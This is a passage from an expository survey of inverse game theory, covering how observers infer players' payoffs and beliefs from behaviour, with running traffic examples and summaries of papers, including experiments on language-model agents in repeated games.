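The methods so far tolerate mistakes at best. *Quantal response* makes use of them. It assumes that a player chooses action *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*a*′)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions, *U*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a* given how the others behave, and λ is the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 the player picks at random. As λ grows, the player almost always picks the best action. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone chooses this way and everyone's expected payoffs take account of the others' mistakes.

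Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

log[P(*a*)/P(*a*′)] = λ[*U*(*a*) − *U*(*a*′)].

So the rarer a mistake is, the more payoff a player must lose by making it. Suppose λ = 1 and the other driver obeys the light. A driver facing green gets 2 by going and 0 by waiting, and so goes 88 per cent of the time. A driver facing red gets −6 by going and 0 by waiting, and so runs the light about once in 400 times. The log-odds of obeying are 2 on green and 6 on red. These are the values of *a* and *b*, which an observer could not recover if drivers always obeyed. But to measure a mistake that happens once in 400 times, the observer needs to see drivers face thousands of red lights.

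*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* applies this idea to zero-sum games. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, taking logarithms turns the equilibrium conditions into *m* + *n* − 2 linear equations. When payoffs are a weighted sum of *d* known features, the weights are unique if *d* of those equations are independent and the observer knows λ. In the paper's test on a simulated Markov game with four states, six steps and five actions per player, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the error in the strategies by two-thirds, from 0.0071 to 0.0024, but the error in the payoffs fell only from 2.46 to 1.44. The two errors are in different units, so only their rates of improvement are comparable, but the estimated strategies can evidently be nearly correct even when the estimated payoffs are not.

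### The missing scale

The observer at the light had to know that λ was 1. Without that knowledge, doubling every payoff and halving λ gives

exp((λ/2) × 2*U*(*a*)) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)),

and every probability stays the same. A driver with payoffs of 2 and −6 and λ = 1 behaves exactly like one with payoffs of 4 and −12 and λ = 1/2. One is careful when little is at stake and the other is careless when a lot is at stake, and no amount of watching them at the light will tell them apart.

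Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, deal with this in zero-sum games by fixing the size of the payoffs in advance. They write the rationality parameter as a temperature τ = 1/λ, so a higher temperature means noisier choices. The equilibrium conditions become

*X*θ = τ*y*,

where θ is the list of payoff weights, *y* contains the logarithms of the observed frequency ratios, and *X* comes from the features and the observed frequencies. Ordinary least squares gives the ratio θ/τ. The method then assumes that θ has length 1. Dividing 1 by the length of the estimated ratio gives τ, and multiplying the ratio by τ gives θ. The answer is unique if *X* has full column rank, meaning that the equations distinguish every feature, and if the players don't choose all their actions equally often.

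In simulated games with ten actions per player, five features and a true temperature of 2, the average error in θ after 10,000 observations was 0.124. A standard method given the correct temperature had an error of 0.140, but its error was 0.503 when given a temperature of 1 and 1.045 when given a temperature of 4. These last two errors are about what the wrong scale alone would produce, because halving a weight vector of length 1 moves it by 0.5 and doubling it moves it by 1.

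The method that has to estimate the temperature did as well as the one that was given it, because it was given the true length of θ instead. Virk and colleagues show that if the assumed length is ten times too large, the estimated temperature will also be ten times too high, although the direction of θ remains accurate. The method therefore recovers how much players care about one feature compared with another, but the scale of the temperature depends on the length the observer assumed. If one group of drivers seems less rational than another on this measure, they may simply have less at stake.

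Evidence from outside the original game could fix the unit in which payoffs are measured. Suppose the town fines drivers 1 unit of payoff for going. The log-odds of going on green then fall by λ, which is 1 for the driver with payoffs of 2 and −6 and 1/2 for the driver with payoffs of 4 and −12.

### When the noise model is wrong

Quantal response assumes that players make mistakes less often when they would lose more payoff, but many mistakes don't follow this pattern. Suppose that 1 per cent of the time a driver doesn't notice the light and goes, and otherwise behaves as before. Drivers now run the red about once in 80 times instead of once in 400. An observer who still assumes quantal response with λ = 1 estimates *b* at about 4.4 instead of 6, while the estimate of *a* hardly changes. The forecast share of drivers who go when the light is broken rises from 25 to about 32 per cent. A longer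 record makes the observer more certain of the wrong value of *b*.

Differences between drivers cause a similar problem. If half of them are careful and half are careless, their combined behaviour may not match the formula for any single λ. The careless half will make most of the mistakes that greatly reduce a driver's payoff, and the observer will infer that such mistakes don't reduce it much.

This makes the gain in identification less impressive. Assuming perfect rationality leaves a wide range of possible payoffs, which contains the true ones if the assumption holds approximately. A specific noise model can narrow the range to a point by using very small probabilities, which are the ones most easily swamped by inattention, mechanical faults and recording errors. An observer who can't check the noise model has good reason to report the range as well as the point.

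### Players who are still learning

Both perfect and quantal equilibrium require behaviour to have settled. Bidders in online advertising auctions constantly adjust their bids, often by computer, and may never settle. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) therefore proposed a weaker assumption for these auctions, that the bidder has low regret, meaning that no single fixed bid would have done much better over the whole period. Fu and colleagues describe this assumption as an alternative to Nash equilibrium.

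Let *v* be what a click is worth to the advertiser. If ε is the largest regret allowed, then for every fixed alternative bid,

*v* × (extra clicks) − (extra cost) ≤ ε.

Say an advertiser gets 10 clicks a day for 10 euros. A higher bid would have brought 14 clicks for 18 euros, and a lower one 6 clicks for 4 euros. If the advertiser has no regret, the four extra clicks can't have been worth more than the 8 euros they would have cost, so *v* is at most 2. The four clicks that the lower bid would have lost must have been worth at least the 6 euros it would have saved, so *v* is at least 1.5. If the advertiser may have up to 2 euros of regret a day, the range widens to between 1 and 2.5.

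The observer doesn't need to know how the advertiser learns, or whether its rivals have settled. The scale problem also disappears, because the advertiser pays in euros and so the value of a click is in euros too. But the observer must know how many clicks each alternative bid would have won, which the auction house can calculate and an outsider usually can't. If ε is too small, there may be no value that fits, and if it is too large, nearly every value will fit.

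Low regret is closely related to correlated equilibrium. Waugh and colleagues point out that some simple learning rules lead to correlated play over time if every player follows one independently. Drivers who have crossed the same bridge for years may have reached such an arrangement without a traffic light.

### Assuming the wrong equilibrium

Suppose an observer doesn't know about the traffic light and assumes that drivers randomise independently. Each driver goes half the time. In the random equilibrium, each driver goes with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the observer concludes that *b* = *a*, when *b* is really 3*a*. Independent drivers who each go half the time would collide in a quarter of their meetings, but these drivers never collide. An observer who records only how often each driver goes will miss this evidence against independence.

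*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares three methods for inferring payoffs, which make different assumptions about equilibrium. An older method, by Bestick and colleagues, looks for payoffs that make the observed frequencies a correlated equilibrium. A new one finds the payoffs and the correlated equilibrium that together make the data most likely, using a known formula for the full set of correlated equilibria in games with two players and two actions each. The third assumes that each driver reacts to the other's last action with quantal-response noise. In this model the two drivers' actions are statistically independent in the long run, so it can't reproduce the effect of a traffic light.

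They drew data from a correlated equilibrium of each of two games with known payoff weights. The first was a version of chicken. In the second, built on the traffic simulator SUMO, two cars approach a junction without signals, and their payoffs depend on features such as time to the junction and the risk of a near-collision. The table gives the average absolute error in the weights after 2,000 observations.

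| Method | Chicken | Simulated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Bestick and colleagues | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Correlated equilibrium, maximum likelihood | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| Noisy reaction to the last action | 0.131 | 0.043 |

The older method did only slightly better than simple guesses, even though it assumed the right kind of equilibrium. In chicken, the true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, so guessing 0.5 for all of them gives an error of 0.15. In the traffic game, most of the 16 weights were close to zero, and guessing zero for all of them gives an error of 0.125. In that game the older method did worse than the noisy-reaction model, which assumed the wrong kind of equilibrium. How a method fits the data can evidently matter as much as the kind of equilibrium it assumes.

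The noisy-reaction model was also unstable. In chicken, its error was 0.155 with 500 observations, 0.433 with 1,000 and 0.131 with 2,000. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues link the jump to the estimated rationality parameters, which rose to 2 at 1,000 observations. Part of the problem may be that λ multiplies the payoff weights everywhere in this model, which makes the two scales hard to separate.

In another test, a signal gave each driver a private recommendation, which the drivers followed. Over 500 meetings, the maximum-likelihood method predicted 86.4 per cent of actions correctly and the older method 41.8 per cent. In a final test, the simulated drivers acted without any coordination. The correlated-equilibrium methods no longer fitted well, and the noisy-reaction model predicted 72.6 per cent of actions. Estimating the drivers' λ instead of fixing it at 1 did not change that accuracy,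 but it better matched how often each combination of actions occurred. The paper reports no accuracy for the other two methods on these data, so it is unclear how much the wrong concept worsens predictions.

### The right equilibrium with the wrong payoffs

Assuming the right kind of equilibrium doesn't guarantee useful payoffs either. Fu and colleagues infer each player's payoffs separately, treating the other players' observed behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. They tried this on a game of chicken in which the first driver always swerved and the second always went straight. The inferred payoffs made that behaviour an exact equilibrium, but they gave the first driver 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the other driver did. In the real game, a driver should go straight if the other swerves, but under the inferred payoffs the first driver would still swerve.

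An auction experiment shows the harm this can do. Four simulated bidders competed in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Fu and colleagues inferred the first bidder's payoffs in two ways. One used a flexible neural network. The other assumed the payoff was the item's value minus the price paid, and estimated only the value. They then made the three rivals value the item less, and measured how much the first bidder would earn by acting on each set of inferred payoffs.

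| Strategy | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copying the original bids | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Neural-network payoffs | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Estimated value only | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against the new rivals, the bidder with neural-network payoffs earned about 79 per cent of what was possible, no better than copying the old bids. The bidder with the estimated value earned almost 99 per cent. Both methods assumed the same equilibrium and learned from the same auctions, but only the second started with the rule for how a bidder's payoff depends on the price.

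That knowledge is easy to get in an auction, where the rules state who pays what. For the drivers at the bridge, Fu and colleagues instead suggest watching the same player face different opponents. A driver who swerves for lorries but not for bicycles probably has some reason for swerving besides liking it.

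## Inferring what each agent believes the game to be

A driver who swerves for lorries may also be wrong about what lorry drivers want. Most of the methods described so far cannot represent this mistake, because they assume that the players know one another's payoffs.

To allow for it, an observer has to distinguish three things. The *true game* contains everyone's real payoffs. A player's *believed game* contains that player's own payoffs and the payoffs they suppose everyone else has. The observer's model is a guess at both. Hypergame theory, the branch of game theory that deals with misperception, makes the same distinction. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a set of players with one perceived game each. These perceived games can differ in the payoffs, the available actions or who is playing. In the survey's example, two people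 play rock-paper-scissors, but one of them doesn't know that scissors is an option.

In the random equilibrium at the bridge, how often each driver goes depends on what that driver believes the other's payoffs are. Suppose the northbound driver wrongly thinks that the southbound driver has an expensive car and would lose 18 in a collision instead of 6. The northbound driver then goes one time in ten, while the southbound driver still goes one time in four. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's payoffs will conclude that the southbound driver loses nine times as much in a collision as they gain from crossing, when the true ratio is three.

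The southbound driver would also do better by going, which earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2 on average, while waiting earns nothing. Each driver is playing an equilibrium of the game they believe in, but the result isn't an equilibrium of the true game.

### Fitting costs to moving cars

An *inverse dynamic game* is an inverse game in which the players act over time, like cars on a motorway. Researchers in this area usually work with costs, which are payoffs with the sign reversed.

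Take two cars in one lane. The rear driver would like to travel at 30 metres per second and the front driver at 15. Both dislike a difference in speed, because it changes the distance between them. If *v* is the rear car's speed and *f* the front car's, their costs might be

rear: (*v* − 30)² + *r*(*v* − *f*)²

front: (*f* − 15)² + *s*(*f* − *v*)²

where *r* and *s* are unknown weights. In equilibrium, neither driver can lower their cost by changing speed slightly, so the derivative of each cost with respect to the driver's own speed is zero:

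(*v* − 30) + *r*(*v* − *f*) = 0 and (*f* − 15) + *s*(*f* − *v*) = 0.

An observer who sees speeds of 24 and 21 can solve these equations and find that both weights are 2. But if small measurement errors lead the observer to record 24.5 and 20.5 instead, the estimate of *r* drops to about 1.4.

Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations*, extend this idea to whole trajectories. Each car has a position, a heading and a speed, and its driver chooses how sharply to turn and accelerate. On a simulated motorway, a driver's cost is a weighted sum of penalties for leaving a preferred lane, departing from a preferred speed, coming close to other cars, and turning or accelerating hard. The observer solves

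minimise over θ, *x*, *u*, λ: Σₜ ‖*y*ₜ − *h*(*x*ₜ)‖²

subject to *G*(*x*, *u*, λ; θ) = 0.

Here θ contains all the drivers' cost weights, *x* the cars' true states and *u* the drivers' controls. The measurements are *y*ₜ, and *h*(*x*ₜ) is what a perfect sensor would have recorded. *G* collects the laws of motion and the equilibrium conditions, which again set derivatives to zero. The multipliers λ account for how a change at one moment alters the car's later states. If the measurements differ in accuracy, the more accurate ones count for more.

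The true trajectory is one of the unknowns to be estimated, so the observer doesn't need to measure all of it. If the sensor records position but not speed, the equilibrium conditions help estimate the speed. The observer must still exclude trivial answers, for example by keeping the weights positive and making them add up to 1. Unknown weights also multiply unknown positions, which makes the problem non-convex, so the answer can depend on the starting guess.

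Peters and colleagues mainly compared the joint method with an older two-stage method, which first smooths the measurements into a plausible trajectory and then looks for weights that come as close as possible to satisfying the equilibrium conditions along it. They simulated two vehicles trying to reach their goals without colliding, and generated 40 sets of measurements at each of 22 noise levels, or 880 in all. Each set covered 25 seconds of driving. When the sensor recorded the full state, the two-stage method produced 104 sets of weights from which no trajectory could be computed. When it recorded position and heading but not speed, there were 218. The joint method had no such failures in either case, and its estimates were more accurate.

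The joint method also did well with short records. In a game of 25 time steps, it predicted the next ten steps better after seeing five steps than the two-stage method did after seeing 15. In one run, a driver turned left early to avoid a car they would meet later. The two-stage method treated the game as over when the observations stopped, so it could account for the turn only by inferring an extreme dislike of being near other cars. It then predicted that the two cars would speed away from each other. The joint method also did better with five cars on a motorway, although it took longer to run in the two-car tests.

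These simulated drivers were all in equilibrium, and their costs had the form the observer assumed. The experiments therefore test how well the method works with poor sensors, but they provide little evidence about drivers who misjudge each other.

### When drivers misjudge each other

The constraint *G* = 0 implicitly assumes that drivers know one another's objectives. It requires a single trajectory to satisfy every driver's conditions at once, so each driver must correctly anticipate the others. More recent work often keeps this assumption. For example, *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) infers cost weights by requiring all agents to follow an equilibrium of one shared game.

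Suppose the two drivers in the single lane both have a weight of 2, but each thinks the other cares only about their own preferred speed. The rear driver expects the front car to travel at 15 and chooses (30 + 2 × 15)/3 = 20. The front driver expects the rear car to travel at 30 and chooses (15 + 2 × 30)/3 = 25. The front car pulls away from the rear one, which neither driver wanted.

An observer who assumes mutual knowledge can't explain why the front car is faster. The front driver prefers the lower speed and would go faster only to match the rear car, so no positive weights make the front car faster than the rear one. The closest fit has both cars travelling at 22.5 metres per second, an error of 2.5 for each. The model only approaches that fit as the weights grow without bound, so the observer would conclude that these drivers care about almost nothing except matching speeds.

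Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, give each agent its own version of the game. They call inference that assumes mutual knowledge level-1 and their own method level-2. Let θᵢᵢ be agent *i*'s own objective and θᵢⱼ its estimate of agent *j*'s. Together these make up Θᵢ, the believed game of agent *i*. The agent computes an equilibrium of that game, which is a plan for everybody, and carries out only its own part. What actually happens is

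*u* = (*û*₁₁, *û*₂₂, …, *û*ₙₙ),

where *û*ᵢⱼ is what agent *i* expects agent *j* to do. The observer looks for the Θ₁, …, Θₙ that make the measurements most likely. If all the Θᵢ are the same, this reduces to the level-1 problem.

The observer estimates each agent's objective and beliefs by gradient descent. It starts with a guess, solves the game each agent believes it is playing, and compares the resulting behaviour with the measurements. Differentiating the equilibrium conditions shows how each agent's plan would change if its objective or beliefs changed slightly. The observer uses this to adjust the guess in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The games can be solved in parallel because each agent plans separately.

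Gradient descent may settle on the wrong answer, since the error isn't a convex function of the parameters even when motion is linear and costs are quadratic. Khan and colleagues prove that it isn't convex using two sets of parameters whose errors are 0.0612 and 0.6025. If the function were convex, the error at the midpoint between the two sets would be at most the average, 0.332, but it is 0.404.

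The main example is a two-lane road with two cars side by side. Both drivers want the lane that one of them already occupies, and the cars must stay at least 2 metres apart. Every 0.3 seconds, each driver replans by solving the game they believe they are playing over the next 1.5 seconds. In 64 simulations with different beliefs about the other driver's target, accurate beliefs led to a safe lane change. Moderate errors often did too, though some of the manoeuvres were aggressive. Larger errors often led to deadlock, which eventually resolved in some intermediate cases.

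Khan and colleagues then compared level-1 and level-2 inference on a deadlock that resolved. Early on, both methods wrongly estimated that the drivers were aiming for the middle of the road. The level-2 method also wrongly attributed the deadlock to each driver's belief that the other was aiming there. All the estimates started at the middle of the road, so this explanation may have been little more than the starting guess. Once the second car began to change lanes, the estimate of its driver's belief quickly became accurate. The estimate of the first driver's belief moved in the right direction but never fully converged, because that belief no longer affected how the first driver drove after the cars separated.

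Both methods eventually found the lane that the drivers wanted, but in this example only level-2 inference could explain the deadlock. Knowing the cause matters for preventing future deadlocks, because better indicators might help drivers who misunderstand each other but not drivers who really want to stay where they are.

For games with linear motion and quadratic costs, Khan and colleagues also put limits on the error of level-1 inference. An agent's equilibrium plan *z*ᵢ solves a set of linear equations. Let *M*ᵢ be the matrix of those equations in the agent's believed game and *M*\* the matrix for the true objectives. The smallest squared error that a level-1 observer can achieve is at most

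½ Σᵢ [σ_max(*M*ᵢ − *M*\*) ‖*z*ᵢ‖ / σ_min(*M*\*)]²,

where σ_max and σ_min are the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a vector. If everyone's beliefs are correct, every *M*ᵢ equals *M*\* and the limit is zero. A similar lower limit depends on how far each agent's matrix is from a kind of average of them all. It is above zero when the differences affect what agents themselves do, and then even a perfect record can't remove the error. In simulated games of three steps, level-1 inference fitted much worse as the agents' beliefs moved apart, while level-2 inference continued to fit well.

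### How far ahead each agent looks

Two drivers with the same wishes and beliefs may still behave differently if one plans further ahead. A driver who brakes late for a crossing may care little about pedestrians or may not have thought about them yet.

*Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park and colleagues, 2024) treats each agent's foresightedness as another unknown. It multiplies agent *i*'s cost at step *t* by γᵢᵗ, where γᵢ is the agent's discount factor. With a factor of 0.6 and steps of a tenth of a second, a cost half a second away counts for about 8 per cent of its full value. The observer estimates the discount factors together with the other parameters, again by gradient descent. The comparison method is the same except that it fixes every discount factor at 1.

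The first experiment simulated two pedestrians crossing a junction diagonally. Both were short-sighted, with true discount factors of 0.6. The researchers generated 2,500 noisy records. When the observer saw only positions, estimating the discount factors made the reconstructed trajectories about 30 per cent more accurate. When the observer also saw speeds, accuracy still improved, but by less as the noise increased.

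The second experiment used a drone recording from Aachen in Germany, in which two pedestrians cross a road while one car waits to turn and another waits behind it. Here the error fell by about 33 per cent on average. This is limited evidence that people differ in foresight, because the recording covers a single encounter of about six and a half seconds and nobody knows the true discount factors. An extra adjustable number for each agent would also tend to improve the fit even if everyone were equally far-sighted. More convincingly, the method usually gave better estimates during the encounter of where people were heading. An exception came when the waiting car moved off, which made its destination easy to infer with either method.

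Foresight can be hard to measure even in simulation. In the pedestrian example, many pairs of discount factors fit the data almost equally well, as long as the two were similar and both above about 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the estimates towards 1, so where the data are uninformative, the estimates partly reflect the penalty. Their model also keeps the level-1 assumption, since all the agents play an equilibrium of one game and so must know how far ahead the others look.

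### Where to stop

If drivers have beliefs about each other's objectives, they presumably also have beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on forever. The level-2 model ends this regress by assuming that each agent thinks everyone else sees the same game it does. In the single-lane example, the rear driver thinks the front driver doesn't mind a difference in speed and knows how much the rear driver minds it.

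The name "level-2" is a little misleading, because the model describes what Trencsenyi and colleagues call a *first-level* hypergame, in which nobody suspects a misunderstanding. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player realises that others may see a different game. The level-2 model therefore can't represent a driver who thinks "she hasn't noticed that I'm indicating".

Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at the third level, partly to keep the calculations manageable and partly because people seldom reason more deeply. The evidence for this comes from experiments on *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. In an experiment by Arad and Rubinstein, described in *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024), 84 per cent of people chose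 strategies that corresponded to levels 0 to 3. This is only an indirect reason to doubt that the regress matters much in practice, because experimenters tell people the payoffs and measure how many steps they think ahead, whereas the drivers here may have the payoffs wrong.

The stronger argument for stopping early is that each further level requires estimating many more parameters from the same data. With *n* agents, level-1 inference estimates *n* objectives and level-2 inference estimates *n*². A third level, covering what each agent thinks each other agent believes, would require *n*³. For five cars, that means 5, 25 and 125 sets of parameters, all estimated from five trajectories.

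Even level 2 can ask too much of the data. The rear driver's speed of 20 fits a weight of 2 and a belief that the front driver's weight is 0. It fits a weight of 4 and a belief of 1 equally well, or 6 and 2. In general, it fits any combination in which

*r* = 2(1 + *ŝ*),

where *ŝ* is what the rear driver believes the front driver's weight to be. Watching the same driver behind people with other preferred speeds wouldn't help, even if the observer and the driver knew those speeds, because every combination on this line predicts the same response to all of them. What would help is a lorry that can't go faster than 15. The rear driver then has no need to guess how it will respond, and would travel at 20 with a weight of 2 but at 18 with a weight of 4.

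When the data are inconclusive, an observer can report a probability distribution instead of a single estimate. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) does this for agents' objectives and also uses other kinds of sensor data when trajectories are uninformative.

Depth of reasoning can be just as hard to infer from behaviour. At the bridge, if a level-0 driver goes, a level-1 driver waits and a level-2 driver goes, so a driver who goes may be thoughtless or may be thinking two steps ahead. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out the same problem in a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure how deeply language models reason. They state that to avoid this problem, a game must lead to a different action at every depth being tested.

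They then built four games that meet this condition and tested how well four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find the best response to an opponent of a certain depth. In a game where two players claim shares of a fixed sum, the models were right 49 to 88 per cent of the time when given a description of the opponent's depth. When given 30 of the opponent's past moves instead, they were right less than 3 per cent of the time, although the moves contained enough information to identify the depth. In another of the games, they were right 80 to 91 per cent of the time from past moves alone.

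The condition also depends on knowing what a level-0 player does. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) shows that any action that deep reasoning can justify can also be justified by level-1 reasoning from some starting belief. An observer who chooses the starting belief after seeing the behaviour can therefore make any player look like a level-1 reasoner.

Some mistaken beliefs don't show in behaviour. Suppose northbound drivers always wait because they wrongly believe that southbound drivers enjoy collisions, and southbound drivers always go because they expect northbound drivers to wait. Everyone does what the others expect, and *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) points out that players in this situation have no reason to revise their beliefs. An observer has no reason to suspect a mistake either, because the same behaviour is an equilibrium of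 the true game.

The simplest way to find out what people believe may be to ask them. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) used data from 394 students who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The students chose a strategy for the whole game and reported which strategies they expected others to use. Some students who chose to defect in every round may have expected opponents to pick strategies at random (level-1 reasoning), while others may have expected constant defection (level-2 reasoning). Only the reported beliefs could distinguish these students, because their choices were identical.

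## Learning payoffs while taking part in the game

The newcomer at the bridge can try something and see what happens, even though it can't survey the other drivers. But its own actions distort what it sees. If it drives north and always waits, southbound drivers will go every time, perhaps because they are bold, because custom gives them priority, or because they have noticed that it always waits. The newcomer also won't learn what crossing is worth to it, because it never crosses. The other drivers may be learning too, so last month's record may be out of date.

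A participant may be unsure even of its own payoffs. A driver new to the town doesn't know how much time the bridge saves, and the saving varies from day to day. *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information* (Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich, 2011) studies an extreme case in which learners see their own payoffs but not anyone else's actions or payoffs.

### Acting on a sampled guess

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks whether AI agents playing a repeated game will settle into an equilibrium without special training. In the harder version of the problem, every agent sees everyone's actions but only its own payoffs, with random noise added. In the standard theory, an agent weighs all the possibilities and chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff. Language models don't do this reliably, and their choices look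 more like random draws, so Kang analyses a looser rule called *posterior-sampling best response*.

The agent keeps a finite list of strategies that the opponent might be following, such as "cooperate, but retaliate for three rounds if exploited", and a finite list of payoff matrices that might be its own. Each entry has a probability. The agent draws one strategy and one matrix according to these probabilities, then chooses the plan that would be best if both were correct.

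Bayesian updating then revises the probabilities. For a payoff matrix *m*,

π*ₜ*(*m*) ∝ π₀(*m*) × ∏ₛ ψ(*r*ₛ; *m*(*a*ₛ)),

where π₀ is the prior, *a*ₛ is the combination of actions in round *s*, *r*ₛ is the payoff the agent received, and ψ is the probability (or density) of that payoff if *m* is right. Suppose a driver thinks a solo crossing is worth either 2 or 0, with equal probability, and that daily variation has a standard deviation of 2. One crossing that turns out to be worth 3 makes the higher value 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. After ten crossings with an average of 2, the odds are about 148 to 1. Ten days of waiting leave them at evens.

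The agent learns its own payoffs in this way, and it learns how the opponent behaves without needing to learn the opponent's payoffs.

An agent that acts on a single draw from its beliefs loses little expected payoff once those beliefs are concentrated. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows its own, its expected loss, judged by its own beliefs, is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. That probability is 0.18 for two candidate strategies at 90 and 10 per cent, and about 0.02 at 99 and 1 per cent. When the agent must also learn its payoffs, the loss is at most 2α + 4δ, where α is the probability still on opponent strategies that would change the agent's decision problem, and δ is the corresponding probability for payoff matrices.

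### What the theorem promises

Kang proves that, with probability 1, play eventually comes as close as one likes to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem doesn't say how long this takes or which equilibrium the players will approach, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The game must not be one, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which every player would do badly by announcing a fixed action in advance.
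- The agent must know the distribution of the noise, and must carry out the plan it has chosen.
- The opponent's real strategy and the agent's real payoff matrix must both be on the menus.
- Evidence from play must eventually move all the probability to entries that pose the same decision problem as the true ones.

The requirement about the opponent's strategy is hard to meet if the opponent is learning too, because its real strategy is then the entire rule by which it updates, samples and responds. Kang points out that this rule is fixed from the start even though the behaviour it produces keeps changing, so there is something stable to learn. But the rule still has to be among the strategies the learner considers, and it is far more complicated than "retaliate for three rounds".

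The theorem guarantees only that the agent learns the payoffs of situations that arise in play, to the extent that they affect its decisions. This can be enough. Suppose a northbound driver always meets a southbound driver who waits. The northbound driver never learns whether a head-on meeting would mean a loss of 6 or 600, but doesn't need to, because neither going nor waiting leads to one.

Payoffs are harder to learn for options that the agent could take but doesn't. Two players who always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma never see the payoff from defecting, yet each has to know that defecting isn't worthwhile. An agent that draws a matrix at random and acts on it can learn this. As long as it gives some probability to a matrix in which defecting is worthwhile, it will occasionally draw that matrix, defect and see the result. The agent may never test a matrix that understates the payoff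 from defecting, but such a matrix leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Kang's theorem covers fewer cases than this reasoning does, because it requires the surviving matrices to agree with the true one on the value of every plan, including plans the agent never tries.

What an agent learns about payoffs with one player also transfers poorly to another. If a pushier driver replaces the patient southbound one, the payoff from a collision starts to matter, and the northbound driver has no data on it.

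### The experiments with language models

Kang tested the rule on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, by having two copies play each other in five games. The first two were the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In the other three, rival shops choose when to run promotions, a helper supports someone who may shirk, and a seller chooses the quality of goods that a buyer can't inspect. Each game ran 20 times for at least 200 rounds, and the scores come from rounds 190 to 200.

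The model chose its actions in three ways. In the base condition, it named an action directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next action and then chose a response. In the third, it inferred which strategy from a menu the opponent was using, and the agent then simulated several plans against that strategy and chose the best.

When the agents knew their payoffs, nearly all of them ended up in some equilibrium, except in the base condition of the quality game, which scored zero. But mutual defection also counts as a success on this measure. Kang therefore also described a particular cooperative pattern to the agents, told them to expect the opponent to follow it, and measured how often they kept to it. Posterior sampling scored at least 99.5 per cent in every game, while the other two methods scored zero in all of them. This fits the theory,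 since an agent that looks only one round ahead has no reason to give up an immediate gain to sustain later cooperation.

In the last experiment, the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy private observations. The table shows how often they kept to the cooperative pattern.

| Game | Base | Predict, then act | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
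| Promotions | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Helper and recipient | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Quality of goods | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The gap is large, but the agents had a lot of help. They knew which pattern to expect, so the experiment shows that they could carry out a cooperative plan but gives little evidence about whether they could find one. The simulation step also did much of the planning that the other two methods left to the model. The candidate payoff matrices helped too. Kang built them by taking the true matrix and shifting each entry by one of nine amounts, spaced evenly around zero. When each player has two actions, this produces 6,561 candidates, and their unweighted average is exactly the true matrix. An agent entering an unfamiliar setting would not have a set of candidates centred on the true payoffs.

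### Deciding whose payoffs to care about

Kang's agents can do without knowing what their opponents want. An agent that is deciding whom to help cannot, because it matters whether a partner will help in return. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, propose an agent called the *Bayesian Reciprocator*, which maximises

*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ.

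For a Reciprocator *i*, *R*ᵢ is its own payoff, *R*ⱼ is player *j*'s payoff, and *B*ᵢⱼ is the probability it assigns to *j* also being a Reciprocator. Everyone can see the payoffs *R*, but not how much each player cares about the payoffs of others. A Selfish player cares only about its own payoff, and an Altruist counts everyone's equally.

Suppose Bob can pay 1 to give Alice 3. As a Reciprocator, he will do so if 3*B* is greater than 1, that is, if he thinks the chance that she is a Reciprocator is above one in three. He starts at 50 per cent, with 25 per cent each for Selfish and Altruist, so he would give. Now suppose Alice moves first and players take the wrong action by accident 5 per cent of the time. If she keeps her money, Bob's probability that she is a Reciprocator falls to 9 per cent, and he keeps his. If she gives, it rises to about 66 per cent, and he gives too.

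The same action can mean something different after a different history. If Bob has just refused to help Alice, a Reciprocator in her place would also refuse, so her refusal raises the probability he assigns to her being a Reciprocator to 66 per cent. If she helps him anyway, that probability falls to 9 per cent, and he concludes that she is probably an Altruist. Bob will then take her help and give nothing back. The Reciprocator values only its own kind, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator".

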